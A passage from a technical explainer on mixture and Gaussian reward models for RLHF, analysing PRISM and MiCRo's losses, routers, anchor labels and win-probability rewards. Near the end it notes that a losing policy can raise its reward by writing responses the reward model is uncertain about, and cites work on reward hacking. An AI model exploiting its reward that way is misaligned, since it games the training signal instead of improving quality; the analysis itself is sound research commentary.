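The reparameterisation trick writes the sample this way to separate the randomness from the model's outputs. Δ and s then appear in an ordinary formula, so gradients can flow back through them and train the whole model.

The number of draws affects what the model learns. With a single draw, the loss is −ln logistic(Δ + s · ε), which is convex in ε. A larger standard deviation therefore always raises the expected loss, so training would shrink it even on pairs that the model gets wrong. With many draws, the code averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm, and a larger standard deviation can lower the loss. MacKay's formula avoids both this problem and the sampling noise but adds a small approximation error.

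### How one label changes the means and variances

The loss for one expert on one pair is −ln P. Differentiating it gives the direction in which a training step moves each quantity:

push on the mean gap Δ = (1 − P) / S

push on the summed variance s² = −(1 − P) · (π/8) · Δ / (2S³)

The first formula is the scalar model's update, 1 − P, divided by S. Because S grows with the variance, an uncertain expert's means move less. Suppose an expert's mean reward is 1 higher for the rejected response than for the chosen one. The update to the gap is 0.70 if both standard deviations are 0.3, 0.51 if they are 1 and 0.12 if they are 5. If the mean is instead 1 higher for the chosen response, the updates are 0.27, 0.24 and 0.10. High variance reduces the second set less because it also moves P down towards 50%, which increases 1 − P.

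Zhou and colleagues call this *gradient gating* and describe it as a reliability gate that protects an expert from ambiguous labels. Their proof lets the variance grow without limit, so the factor 1/S goes to zero, and their method diagram labels the uncertain expert "Gradient Blocked". But PRISM keeps each standard deviation between 0.3 and 5, so 1/S stays between 0.22 and 0.97, and even the most uncertain expert learns at more than a fifth of the full rate, before counting the change in P.

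The gate may do much less than that in practice. Zhou and colleagues plot the average uncertainties for their test sets on an axis from 0.2 to 0.45, and they call the quantity both σ and variance. A typical standard deviation is below 0.7 if the figures are variances and below 0.45 if they are standard deviations. Either way, 1/S is at least 0.86 for a typical pair, a reduction of at most 14%, although individual training pairs could have much higher variances. PRISM's optimiser, AdamW, also weakens the effect because it divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. The gate therefore matters only when it shrinks some pairs' gradients more than others'.

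The sign in the second formula depends on Δ, which is positive if the expert ranked the pair correctly and negative if it didn't. The variance therefore falls for correct rankings and rises for incorrect ones. Sun, Cheng and colleagues explain this by the shape of the logistic curve, which bends downwards above zero and upwards below it. Spreading a correct gap of 1 equally over 0 and 2 lowers the average probability from 73% to 69%, while spreading an incorrect gap of −1 equally over −2 and 0 raises it from 27% to 31%. With both standard deviations at 1, a contradicting label raises the variance about twice as strongly as an agreeing label lowers it.

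This could leave an expert stuck, because a wrong prediction raises the variance, which slows the correction of the means and keeps the prediction wrong for longer. Zhou and colleagues describe the rise in variance favourably, as an expert "admitting ignorance", but it looks the same whether the labels really conflict or the expert just hasn't learned the pattern yet. PRISM caps the standard deviation, which limits the slowdown and keeps the expert from getting completely stuck.

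Their analysis also covers only one label at a time. Suppose many annotators compare the same two responses, and a share q of them choose the first. With Δ and P now measured for the first response, the average pushes are

on the mean gap: (q − P) / S

on the summed variance: −(q − P) · (π/8) · Δ / (2S³)

Both are zero when P equals q. The variance rises only when the expert is overconfident, so disagreement alone doesn't raise it. If the vote on the dark joke splits evenly, the expert can shrink its mean gap to zero, which makes the prediction 50% and removes any push on the variance.

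Variance becomes useful when the mean can't make the correction by itself. Suppose annotators usually prefer longer explanations but have no consistent preference about the length of poems. The mean is a weighted sum of the features in the backbone's vector. If those features record length and topic separately, a mean that increases with length for explanations must also increase with length for poems. The standard deviation head can then predict a larger standard deviation for poems, which brings those preference predictions closer to 50%. In that case, the head has learned where a linear mean fits badly, which may or may not be where people disagree.

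### How the experts come to differ

Eight experts that all fit the same pairs need some reason to learn different things. One source of difference is the loss, which a builder can write in two ways. The first is the *mixture likelihood*, which averages the experts' probabilities and then takes the logarithm:

mixture loss = −ln( (1/K) · Σₖ Pₖ )

The second takes the logarithms first and averages them:

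separate losses = −(1/K) · Σₖ ln Pₖ

Here K is the number of experts and Pₖ is expert k's probability for the chosen response. The code differs by one line, but the training is very different. Under separate losses, every expert gets a fixed share, 1/K, of its own update. Under the mixture loss, expert k's share is

Rₖ = Pₖ / Σⱼ Pⱼ

This share is the expert's *responsibility* for the pair. Experts that explain the label better get more of the update.

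Consider two experts with very low variance, one of which gives the chosen response an 88% chance of being preferred and the other 12%. Under separate losses, the gradients on their mean gaps have magnitudes of 0.06 and 0.44, so the label pulls the dissenting expert towards the other more than seven times as strongly as it moves the expert that agreed with it. Under the mixture loss, both magnitudes are about 0.1. The mixture loss therefore does much less to pull a dissenting expert away from its own standard, and a label that agrees with that standard will reinforce it.

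With separate losses, the experts do not compete, because no expert's loss depends on any other expert. If the standard deviations were fixed, each loss would be an ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on a weighted sum, which has no separate local minima for different experts to settle in, so all eight would move toward the same predictions. Only their different starting weights, a limited number of training steps and the standard deviation heads could keep their predictions different.

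Even under the mixture loss, experts compete less strongly than the components of an ordinary mixture of Gaussians fitted to observed numbers. In that setting, one component can assign a point thousands of times the density that another does. A preference label has only two outcomes, so an expert that gives the observed label 100% assigns it only twice the probability of an expert that gives it 50%. If one of eight experts gives the chosen response 95% and the rest give 50%, the first gets 21% of the responsibility and the others get 11% each. Experts therefore need many pairs with a consistent pattern to specialise.

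Specialising also lowers the loss only slightly. On a single pair, experts that predict 88% and 12% average to 50%, so they do no better than two experts that both predict 50%. Differences between experts help only through patterns across several pairs, and in the earlier example of three responses and two groups, the true mixture's loss was only 0.0025 lower than the best scalar model's. When all the experts start alike, small differences between them lower the loss only on pairs where their shared prediction is overconfident. A higher variance within each expert would lower the loss on the same pairs, so disagreement between experts and variance within them are competing ways to correct overconfidence.

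The PRISM paper doesn't make clear which loss the method uses. Zhou and colleagues say they optimise the mixture likelihood with equal weights on the experts, and that the experts "bid" for data according to their confidence. But they never write out the loss for this stage, and their appendix derives the gradients of −ln P for a single expert, without the responsibility factor that a mixture likelihood would add. One of their baselines, a set of heads on a shared backbone, explicitly uses an equally weighted sum of Bradley-Terry losses.

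The results also don't settle whether PRISM used a mixture loss or separate losses. On RPR, a synthetic dataset in which every preference reverses under some other context, the experts split into two groups with strongly negative correlations between them. Competition under a mixture loss would produce this split, but if the reversed labels cancel out, separate losses would barely move the experts from their starting weights, which could also leave some of them pointing in opposite directions. Heads 0 and 1 ended up with identical roles, both covering complexity and verbosity. Separate losses would tend to produce such duplicates, but a mixture loss can get stuck with them too. Anyone reproducing PRISM can check its published code to see whether the logarithm is taken before or after averaging.

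### What pairwise labels leave undetermined

Two heads can make the same predictions on every training pair but have different means and variances. One reason is that each expert has a free offset, which cancels out of Δ but affects any later calculation that compares different experts' scores.

The mean gap also trades off against the variance. A prediction of 68% can come from a gap of 0.77 with both standard deviations at 0.3, a gap of 1 with both at 1, or a gap of 3.40 with both at 5. When a training label favors a less confident prediction, it doesn't determine whether the gap should shrink or the standard deviations should grow.

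Under the probit form the trade-off is exact. Fang and colleagues proved that rescaling every mean and standard deviation by the same factor leaves the predictions unchanged. PRISM's first stage avoids this because the 1 inside S does not scale with the rest. Doubling a gap of 1 and standard deviations of 1 raises its prediction from 68% to 73%. The change is smaller at high variance, where doubling a gap of 1 and standard deviations of 2.5 raises the prediction only from 60% to 61%, so the two settings would be hard to tell apart using noisy labels.

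A comparison also does not show which of its two responses has the wider spread. The formula contains only the sum of the variances, so two standard deviations of 1 have nearly the same effect as 0.3 and 1.38. If a prediction about a plain answer and a strange one is unreliable, the strange answer might be the entire cause, but training on the label moves both standard deviations in the same direction.

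With several experts, wide spread within one expert and disagreement between experts can also produce the same preference probability. One expert with a gap of 1 and standard deviations of 1 predicts a probability of 68%, as do two equally weighted experts with gaps of 2.1 and −0.1 and standard deviations of 0.3. The single expert describes a mild and uncertain preference, while the pair describes one group with a strong preference and another with almost none.

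More comparisons among the same responses would help. With n responses to one prompt, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each with its own preference rate. Fitting one Gaussian per response requires determining n − 1 mean gaps and n standard deviations. Four responses give six rates for seven unknowns, so at least five responses are necessary, even if the rates are known exactly. Eight experts with known, equal weights have eight times as many unknowns, and the rates don't outnumber them until there are 33 responses and 528 pairs, each with enough annotators to measure its rate. Preference datasets usually have two responses per prompt and often one label.

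In practice, the heads make up for the missing comparisons by using the same weights for every prompt. If strange answers tend to have wide spreads, the standard deviation head can learn this from the many comparisons involving them, even though no single comparison shows it. This works only when the backbone's vector contains the relevant feature and the spread depends on it in the simple form built into the head. The resulting standard deviations are partly a product of that form, and a different backbone or head could predict equally well with different standard deviations.

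### Anchor labels

For a single Gaussian, Fang and colleagues resolve these ambiguities with *anchor labels*, which classify each response as below both of two thresholds, between them or above both. They train the model with the usual preference loss plus a weighted anchor loss, which penalises it for giving the correct class a low probability. Because each label applies to a single response, the labels remove the ambiguity in how variance is split between two responses.

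How well this works depends on where the thresholds are set. If they are too close together, the two labels are nearly always the same and the second adds little. If they are too extreme, almost every response falls on the same side of each one, and the labels also carry little information. Fang and colleagues set them at matching upper and lower quantiles of the scores they convert into labels.

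They also prove that the estimated means and standard deviations approach the true ones as the data grow, at a rate that depends on the smaller of the preference and anchor datasets. The proof assumes that the true functions are smooth and that the reward really has a Gaussian distribution. The rate is extremely slow for vectors as long as a language model's. The error bound is proportional to the number of examples raised to the power −α / (2α + d), where α measures smoothness and d is the length of the vector. With α = 2 and d = 3,072, ten times as much data would reduce the bound by about 0.15%. The theorem therefore shows that the anchors make the answer unique, but it is little help in estimating how many labels a builder needs.

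In their simulation with known means and variances, the anchored model recovered both, while the models trained on pairs alone did not. On real data, Fang and colleagues compared a scalar model, a Gaussian trained on pairs and a Gaussian with added anchors, all built on a three-billion-parameter Llama model. The benchmarks RewardBench and PPE-P measure how often a reward model picks the preferred response. The anchored results below use labels from a language model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

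| Training data and benchmark | Scalar | Gaussian, pairs only | Gaussian with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, RewardBench | 71.7% | 73.2% | 80.4% |
| MultiPref, PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| HelpSteer3, RewardBench | 79.4% | 78.7% | 83.8% |
| HelpSteer3, PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% | 61.4% |

A variance head trained on pairs alone made little difference to accuracy and was slightly worse than the scalar model in three of the four cases. Anchors helped considerably on RewardBench but hardly at all on PPE-P. In a test with a smaller backbone, the anchored models still outperformed nearly all the baselines on RewardBench with half the anchor labels.

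Fang and colleagues attribute the improvement to identification, but their comparison can't separate that from the simpler effect of extra information. The anchor labels contain a strong judge's opinion of each response, which neither the scalar model nor the plain Gaussian had. Training a scalar model on the same labels would show how much of the gain comes from this information. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also adds quality labels, in a step called Region Flooding Tuning that moves each response's probability into the matching range of grades, and reports accuracy gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models. Those gains are for the whole method, so they don't show how much the extra information contributes either.

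When the Gaussian was trained on pairs alone, its predicted standard deviation correlated strongly with its predicted mean, which suggests that much of the information in the standard deviation was already in the mean. Adding anchors weakened the correlation. This doesn't prove that the new standard deviations are right, since quality and disagreement might really be related, but the strong correlation without anchors is a reason to distrust a variance head trained only on pairs.

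Two thresholds on overall quality are too few for a mixture, so the natural extension of PRISM would be to use separate anchors for each standard, such as whether a response is accurate enough and whether it is funny enough. But the experts would then need to match those standards from the start, and PRISM would lose its main practical advantage of discovering the experts from ordinary preference pairs in the first stage.

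### PRISM's settings and signs of failed training

Zhou and colleagues train the first stage for two epochs, or passes through the data, with a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of 0.001 that warms up over the first 5% of training. They can use this rate because only the small heads are learning; it would be far too high for a whole language model. Their largest dataset, Preference-700K, combines several public collections. Two passes through 700,000 pairs would take about 87,500 training steps. Because the backbone is frozen, a builder can compute each response's vector once and store it. Repeating the first stage with a different loss or random seed would then take little compute. At two bytes per number, the vectors for 1.4 million responses would take about 9 gigabytes.

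Those repeat runs are useful because the training loss can look healthy when the mixture has failed. The minimum check is to compare the loss on held-out pairs with that of a scalar head on the same vectors. If the two are equal, the extra parts have added nothing to the predictions. Other failures show up in the experts' outputs:

| Sign | Probable cause | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts' mean gaps are almost perfectly correlated on held-out pairs | Separate losses, or a mixture loss that has settled with duplicates | Check the order of the logarithm and the average; use fewer experts |
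| Most standard deviations are near 0.3 | The means explain the labels, or the vectors don't show which pairs are contentious | Compare with scalar experts, which may do as well |
| Most standard deviations are near 5 | Variances rose before the means had learned | Hold the standard deviations fixed at first, then release them |
| One expert predicts about 50% on every pair | Small mean gaps and a high variance | Restart that expert or remove it |
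| Standard deviations closely follow the means | Pairwise labels have not determined the variance | Add anchor labels |
| Predictions match across random seeds but standard deviations don't | Several sets of variances fit equally well | Don't use the variances in later decisions |

A test for duplicate experts should compare each expert's gap in mean reward between paired responses, not the means themselves, because an expert's arbitrary offset for each prompt can hide a match or create a false one. PRISM's heads 0 and 1 could still differ by this test. Zhou and colleagues assigned their roles from accuracy on groups of pairs, and two experts can be equally accurate while making different mistakes.

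Standard deviations that reach a limit tend to stay there because the logistic function that keeps them in range flattens at both ends. At 0.4 or 4.9, a given change in the head's raw output moves the standard deviation only a twelfth as much as it would in the middle of the range. An expert at the lower limit behaves almost like a scalar head. An expert at the upper limit needs a mean gap of about 10 to predict a 90% preference, so its means have to grow very large before it can predict strong preferences.

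## Learning which experts apply to a prompt

After the first stage, PRISM has eight experts that may prefer different responses to the same prompt, and no way to choose between them. In the second stage, Zhou and colleagues freeze the experts and train only the router on preference pairs for three epochs, with batch size 16 and learning rate 0.0003. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the whole mixture gives to the chosen response. To calculate that probability, an implementer has to decide whether the same expert must score both responses or different experts can score each.

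### One standard or two

Let pₖⱼ be the probability that A beats B when expert k scores A and expert j scores B. In the probit form that PRISM uses at this stage,

pₖⱼ = Φ( (μₖ(A) − μⱼ(B)) / √(σₖ(A)² + σⱼ(B)²) )

The *same-expert likelihood* uses one expert for both responses and averages over the experts:

P(A over B) = Σₖ πₖ(x) · pₖₖ

The *cross-expert likelihood*, which PRISM uses, draws an expert for each response independently:

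P(A over B) = Σₖ Σⱼ πₖ(x) · πⱼ(x) · pₖⱼ

The same-expert likelihood models a person who judges both responses by one standard, and the weights represent uncertainty about which standard that is. The cross-expert likelihood models the comparison as if one person rated A for humour, another rated B for safety, and the higher rating won. That could suit data in which separate annotators each rate one response on a common scale, but in an ordinary preference pair, one annotator reads both responses and picks one.

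The same mismatch appears in Siththaranjan and colleagues' work on hidden context. They describe human feedback as a process in which the context is drawn once and used to value both responses, but the models they fit draw each response's value independently. They had little alternative because their models give each response a separate distribution. PRISM's experts link the two responses' scores, but the cross-expert likelihood discards that link.

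The earlier two-expert example shows the difference. Expert 1 has a weight of 0.7 and gives A and B means of 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.5. Expert 2 has a weight of 0.3 and gives them means of −1 and 1, with standard deviations of 1. The last column below shows the effect of adding 3 to both of expert 2's means.

| Expert scoring A | Expert scoring B | Weight | Chance that A wins | Chance after the shift |
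|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.49 | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.21 | 50% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.21 | 19% | 96% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.09 | 8% | 8% |
| Cross-expert likelihood | | | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Same-expert likelihood | | | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The same-expert value is 0.7 × 92% + 0.3 × 8%, or 0.67. The cross-expert value is 0.60, because 42% of its weight goes to comparisons between different experts' scores. That share grows with the number of experts, reaching 87.5% with eight equally weighted experts. Even if one of the eight has a weight of 0.65 and the others have 0.05 each, it is 56%.

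### Adding a constant to one expert

After the shift, expert 2 still scores B two points higher than A, so its first-stage predictions and the same-expert value are unchanged. The cross-expert value rises from 0.60 to 0.66. Pairwise labels don't determine each expert's zero point, so the training data give no reason to prefer either cross-expert value.

Shifting one expert's means can even change which response is predicted to win. Suppose the weights are 0.6 and 0.4 and every standard deviation is 0.5. Expert 1 gives A and B means of 1 and 0, and expert 2 gives them −1.5 and 2.5. A's chance of winning is 55% under the same-expert likelihood and 34% under the cross-expert likelihood. Adding 3 to both of expert 2's means raises the cross-expert figure to 57%, although the difference between A's and B's means is unchanged within each expert.

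The size of these offsets in a trained model is hard to know. A plain gradient step in the first stage changes an expert's weights only along the difference between the two responses' vectors. Training on the labels doesn't directly correct the part of the score that comes from what the vectors share, such as the topic. That part depends on the random starting weights and on side effects of other updates. Two training runs could therefore produce the same first-stage predictions but different routers.

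The router controls only the weights, so it can't remove the offsets between experts, but it can avoid their effect by concentrating its weight on one expert. Suppose two experts each give the chosen response a 90% chance of winning, but their zero points are far apart. With equal weights, the cross-expert likelihood is only 70%, because half the weight falls on comparisons between different experts, which the offset decides. Moving all the weight to either expert raises it to 90%. The same-expert likelihood is 90% for any weights, so training on it doesn't push the router toward a single expert.

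One of the two reasons Zhou and colleagues give for the cross terms is that a prompt may call for several criteria at once. But a person who cares about both humour and safety usually considers both qualities in both responses. A better model of that person would add up each response's expert scores, weighted by the router, and compare the totals. In the first example, the totals differ by 0.1, and A wins 56% of the time if the experts' errors are independent. Adding a constant to all of one expert's scores doesn't change this comparison.

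Their other reason is that averaging over all pairs of experts gives smooth, informative gradients. The same-expert likelihood is also smooth, and it too updates the weight of every expert. When A is the chosen response in the first example, the training step on expert 1's raw output, which the softmax turns into a weight, is proportional to 0.26 under the same-expert likelihood and 0.34 under the cross-expert likelihood. After the shift of 3, the cross-expert figure falls to 0.27. The cross terms strengthen the signal in this example, but by an amount that depends on an arbitrary constant.

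Neither reason seems strong enough to justify the dependence on offsets. An experiment could still show that the cross terms help in practice, but Zhou and colleagues don't report training a router on the same-expert likelihood for comparison. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) provides some related evidence from models with one Gaussian per response. A version that treated the two responses' scores as independent was worse at predicting preferences and at spotting divisive responses than a version trained to match annotators' disagreement. The two versions also had different training objectives, so independence may not explain the whole gap.

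A builder who wants to keep PRISM's heads can train the router on the same-expert likelihood by changing one line of code. An easy first test is to add constants to one expert's means and measure how much the trained model's predictions change.

### MiCRo's router

MiCRo, the mixture of scalar Bradley-Terry heads, uses the same-expert likelihood, so offsets cancel out of its routing. It also trains its router in both stages. In the first, Shen and colleagues train the heads and the router together by maximising

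P(A over B) = Σₖ fₖ(x) · logistic(rₖ(A) − rₖ(B))

where fₖ is the router's weight for head k and rₖ is that head's score. They add a penalty on concentrated weights to keep one head from taking over.

In the second stage, they freeze the heads and adapt the router with the Hedge algorithm, a standard method for weighting a panel of experts by past performance. Each training example contains a prompt, a piece of context, two responses and a label. If head k gives the chosen response probability pₖ, Hedge sets a target weight for that head:

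target weight of head k ∝ fₖ · pₖ^(1/t)

Here t is a temperature. Shen and colleagues then train the router towards these targets, which they recompute at the start of each of ten epochs.

The temperature is 0.001 on HelpSteer2 and 0.0001 on RPR, the synthetic dataset in which preferences reverse with context. These settings make the targets almost all-or-nothing, so each example in effect trains the router to pick the head that gives the chosen response the highest probability. If two heads have equal weights and give the chosen response probabilities of 80% and 79%, the first gets a target weight about 290,000 times the second's at a temperature of 0.001.

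This can reward overconfidence. Suppose head 1 is right 95% of the time and always gives its preferred response an 80% chance, while head 2 is right 60% of the time and always gives its preferred response a 99% chance. Head 2 is chosen as the target whenever it is right. If the router can't tell the examples apart, it learns to give head 2 a weight of about 60%. A router trained directly on the same-expert likelihood would put all its weight on head 1 if the two heads' errors are independent.

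Shen and colleagues use 50 context-labelled examples per attribute, or 250 in total for HelpSteer2 and 450 for RPR. Most of the gain in average accuracy comes by that point, but some attributes need more examples. On creativity, the best head ranked 90% of test pairs correctly, while the routed mixture ranked 63% correctly with 50 examples per attribute and 67% with 150. They chose the best head using the test results, which slightly inflates its score, but the gap is too large for that to be the main cause. The mixture scored lower mainly because the router did not learn to favor the head that predicted creativity well.

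HyRe sets the weights from labelled examples of the test task instead of from a description. Its results support this reading. With MiCRo's heads and 16 such examples per attribute, HyRe reached an average accuracy of 90% on RPR, compared with 82% for the context-aware router.

Adding heads makes routing harder, as Zhou and colleagues also found with PRISM. Shen and colleagues suggest merging heads whose predictions are highly correlated on held-out data. They also recommend auditing each head on safety datasets, because heads that form without supervision may learn harmful preferences. If a head gives unusually high scores to rejected responses, the developer can mask it without retraining the others.

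### What the routers read

In both systems, context is text that accompanies the prompt. In one RPR example, a user asks for a house layout in HTML and CSS, and the context specifies clear, easy-to-follow instructions. HelpSteer2 has no such text, so Shen and colleagues wrote one fixed description for each attribute. The description for verbosity calls for an expansive and detailed response.

A router can do well on HelpSteer2 by recognising five sentences. That ability is useful if an application offers a fixed set of styles, but HelpSteer2 is a weak test of whether the router can work out what a user wants. RPR is harder because its criteria vary from prompt to prompt, but each criterion still states the standard outright. Shen and colleagues list this as a limitation and note that real users often reveal their intent indirectly, through earlier turns of a conversation or their behaviour.

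Context is optional in PRISM. Zhou and colleagues describe their context-labelled set as small but do not give its size, although they say they trained MiCRo on exactly the same data. In their formulas, each expert scores the response together with the whole input, including any context, so the router may not be the only part of PRISM that uses the context.

When a prompt comes without context, the weights from both routers depend only on the prompt. A request for a joke might get a high weight on humour because most people who make that request want humour. A user who wanted a safe joke for a school assembly, but didn't say so, would get the same weights as anyone else who sent that prompt.

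The RPR dataset shows the limit of choosing experts from the prompt alone. One prompt asks for a painting of mountains in the fall. One response suggests using the changing leaves to symbolise time passing, and the other recommends warm colours. The dataset pairs the prompt with two criteria, one about symbolism and one about colour theory, and the preferred response depends on which applies. Without the criterion, the two cases have the same input, so every model gets exactly one of them right, and the best a mixture can do is give each response a 50% probability of being preferred.

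MiCRo and PRISM may behave differently on ordinary prompts without context. MiCRo's router learns from such prompts in its first stage, so it starts the second stage with sensible weights, although that stage could overwrite some of them. PRISM's router has no training before the second stage. Zhou and colleagues say they use a large pool of unlabelled preference data alongside the context-labelled set, but they don't say how much of it they use to train the router. If the router was trained on few prompts without context, its weights for them would be unreliable.

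### Evidence that the experts specialise

Zhou and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence that PRISM's experts learn different standards. The first is the rank correlations between the experts' preferences. On RPR, these show the two opposing groups mentioned earlier. On HelpSteer2, the correlations are positive and form clusters, which suggests that the experts differ in emphasis but seldom oppose each other.

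They then measured each expert's accuracy on pairs grouped by attribute, and used the results to give each expert a role:

| Expert | Strongest attributes | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Complexity, verbosity | Subjective |
| 1 | Complexity, verbosity | Subjective |
| 2 | Helpfulness, correctness, factual accuracy | Objective |
| 3 | Helpfulness, coherence, clarity, user-friendliness, factual accuracy | Objective |
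| 4 | Creativity, storytelling, linguistic creativity | Subjective |
| 5 | Correctness, clarity, rigour, user-friendliness, teaching, factual accuracy | Consensus |
| 6 | Creativity, storytelling, linguistic creativity, humour | Subjective |
| 7 | Coherence, clarity, rigour, factual accuracy | Objective |

The router gives most of its weight to the objective experts for rigour and factual accuracy, and seldom uses them for humour or verbosity. It does the reverse with the subjective experts. For creativity and storytelling, it spreads its weight over both groups and uses expert 5 as a fallback.

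These results are good evidence that the experts differ and that the router has learned something about when to use them, but weaker evidence that the experts apply eight distinct standards. Experts 0 and 1 have the same role, experts 4 and 6 differ only in humour, and four of the eight are strong on factual accuracy. Zhou and colleagues also wrote the role descriptions after looking at the accuracies, so the roles need testing on new data. Some accuracies rest on few examples. RPR's test set has 53 pairs for clarity, and an accuracy of 80% on 53 pairs has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points.

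Concentrated routing might partly reflect the pressure from offsets. But offsets alone wouldn't send factual questions to one group of experts and jokes to another, so the pattern across attributes probably comes from the experts' abilities. This pattern is less surprising when the router's context includes which attribute applies.

MiCRo's results are easier to examine because Shen and colleagues publish the accuracy of every head. Three of its ten heads on RPR show the range:

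| Attribute | Single scalar head | MiCRo head 1 | MiCRo head 4 | MiCRo head 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 47% | 9% | 100% | 92% |
| Scientific rigour | 33% | 13% | 95% | 89% |
| Factual accuracy | 42% | 8% | 96% | 87% |
| Creativity | 68% | 86% | 33% | 46% |
| Linguistic creativity | 87% | 90% | 28% | 65% |
| Humour | 88% | 89% | 35% | 94% |

A head that is right about factual accuracy 8% of the time reliably scores the less factual response higher, so reversing its choices would make it right 92% of the time. Heads 1 and 4 are nearly opposite, so much of the variety among MiCRo's heads lies along one line, from plain and factual to creative. But head 9 does well on both factual accuracy and humour, which no point on that line would predict.

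Much of this structure comes from how the researchers built the training data. Shen and colleagues made a separate set of preference pairs for each attribute, labelling the response with the higher rating on that attribute as the chosen one. They removed pairs on which every attribute agreed, then mixed the rest together without saying which attribute each label came from. The same pair can therefore appear twice, with one response preferred for correctness and the other for verbosity. Zhou and colleagues say they use these datasets to simulate inconsistent human annotation. Experts that divide by attribute have recovered a conflict that researchers put into the data. Doing so without attribute labels is a real achievement, but it doesn't show that the annotators themselves fall into groups.

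### Groups of people and kinds of prompt

The experts in a mixture can specialise even if all annotators have the same preferences. Suppose every annotator wants rigour in science answers and humour in jokes. One expert could learn to score science answers and another to score jokes, with the router sending each prompt to the right expert. The experts would then represent topics rather than communities with different values.

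To find groups of people, an analyst needs to know which labels came from the same person. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) studies a mixture of Bradley-Terry models in which each user makes several comparisons and has the same type in all of them. All users of a type share the same scores. In PRISM and MiCRo, by contrast, the weights depend on the input, and neither model uses the annotator's identity.

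Even when we know who made each choice, single choices between two responses may not be enough. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) criticises methods that assume uniform preferences and rely on binary comparisons. An earlier version, *DPO with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2025), introduces a clustering algorithm that looks for hidden types of user while training on their preferences.

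Asking the same annotator twice gives a direct test of whether disagreement is stable. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous binary labels can't separate lasting disagreement from random choice. Repeated labels from the same annotator can:

(disagreement between two people) − (disagreement between one person's two answers) = V / 2

Each disagreement is the probability that two labels for the same pair differ. V measures how much people's underlying preferences vary. It is the variance, across annotators, of each annotator's average label, where A counts as 1 and B as −1.

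In the earlier population, 70% of annotators prefer A to B with probability 88%, and the other 30% do so with probability 12%. Two people chosen at random disagree 45% of the time, but one person asked twice gives different answers only 21% of the time. If everyone instead preferred A with probability 65%, the overall vote would be the same, but both disagreement rates would be 45%.

The result assumes that the two answers are independent once the annotator's preferences are known. If an annotator remembers the first answer and repeats it, a random choice would look like a stable preference, so the repeats should be far apart in time. Forced choices also hide ties and refusals. Saravanan and colleagues show that repeats don't reveal how common these are, so a study needs to let annotators decline to choose.

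Measuring V accurately for a single pair could take thousands of judgements, so a practical study would pool repeats over many pairs. But a stable disagreement about one pair doesn't show that the people on each side would also agree with each other on other pairs. To test this, an analyst could take prompts on one topic, use half of each annotator's labels to find the expert that fits that person best, and check whether that expert predicts the other half better than the router's weights do. Shuffling the annotators' names within each prompt would show how much improvement to expect by chance. If the experts represent topics, knowing the annotator shouldn't improve the predictions. RPR is unsuitable for this test because its labels vary with the stated criterion, not with the annotator.

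## Turning the distribution into a policy reward against a baseline response

A policy optimiser needs one number for each response, so it can't directly use eight means, eight standard deviations and eight weights. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM is limited because standard reinforcement learning compresses the reward model's distribution back into a scalar. The developer's method of compression determines how much of the mixture's information reaches the policy.

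Zhou and colleagues trained policies with four rewards. PRISM-MoG compares the policy's response with a *baseline response*, a fixed response that the dataset provides for the same prompt. PRISM-Uniform makes the same comparison but gives every expert equal weight. PRISM-Weight is the router-weighted average of the experts' means, with no baseline. Single-BT is the score from an ordinary scalar head.

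### The win probability and its slope

The main text of the PRISM paper describes PRISM-MoG's reward as the probability that the policy's response beats the baseline, or the *win probability*. Suppose first that each response has a single Gaussian, and call the policy's response A and the baseline B. With Δ = μ(A) − μ(B) and s = √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²), Thurstone's formula gives

win probability = Φ(Δ / s)

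The slope of this curve is the extra reward for a small improvement in A's mean:

slope = φ(Δ / s) / s

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The slope is steepest when A is level with the baseline, and it flattens when A is far ahead or far behind. The table gives the win probability at several mean gaps, with the slope in brackets. A negative gap has the same slope as the matching positive one.

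| Mean gap | Scalar head, logistic rule | Gaussians, both s.d. 0.3 | Gaussians, both s.d. 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (0.25) | 50% (0.94) | 50% (0.28) |
| 1 | 73% (0.20) | 99% (0.06) | 76% (0.22) |
| 2 | 88% (0.10) | above 99.9% (0.00001) | 92% (0.10) |
| 4 | 98% (0.02) | above 99.9% (almost 0) | 99.8% (0.005) |

This kind of reward doesn't require a distribution, as the scalar column shows. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Preference as Reward (PAR), which takes an ordinary scalar model and uses logistic(r(A) − r(B)), the Bradley-Terry probability that A beats B, as the reward. Fu, Zhao and colleagues argue that a reward should have an upper limit, because very high scores tend to diverge from real quality, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off. A scalar model with this reward is the natural control for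 testing what the Gaussians add.

For a mixture, PRISM uses a cross-expert likelihood, which is a weighted average of such Gaussian win probabilities over every pair of experts. The same-expert version averages over single experts, each scoring both responses.

A mixture's win-probability curve can also be flat in the middle. Suppose two experts have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and all their standard deviations are 0.3. Expert 1's mean score for A is 2 above its mean for the baseline, and expert 2's is 2 below. The same-expert win probability is 70%. If the policy halves A's deficit under expert 2, the win probability rises by only 0.3 percentage points, because A still loses nearly every comparison under that expert. Expert 2 adds little to the reward until A's score is close to the baseline's under that expert. With standard deviations of 1, the same improvement would add about 5 percentage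 points.

Higher variance moves a Gaussian's win probability towards 50%, from above or below. Suppose the baseline has a standard deviation of 1 and response A's mean is 1 higher. A's win probability is 83% if its own standard deviation is 0.3, and 58% if it is 5. If A's mean is instead 1 lower, the probabilities are 17% and 42%. The reward therefore penalises uncertainty only when the response is ahead. A policy that is losing to the baseline can raise its reward by writing responses the reward model is uncertain about, which is the opposite of the protection Zhou and colleagues hope the variance will provide.

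### How good the baseline should be

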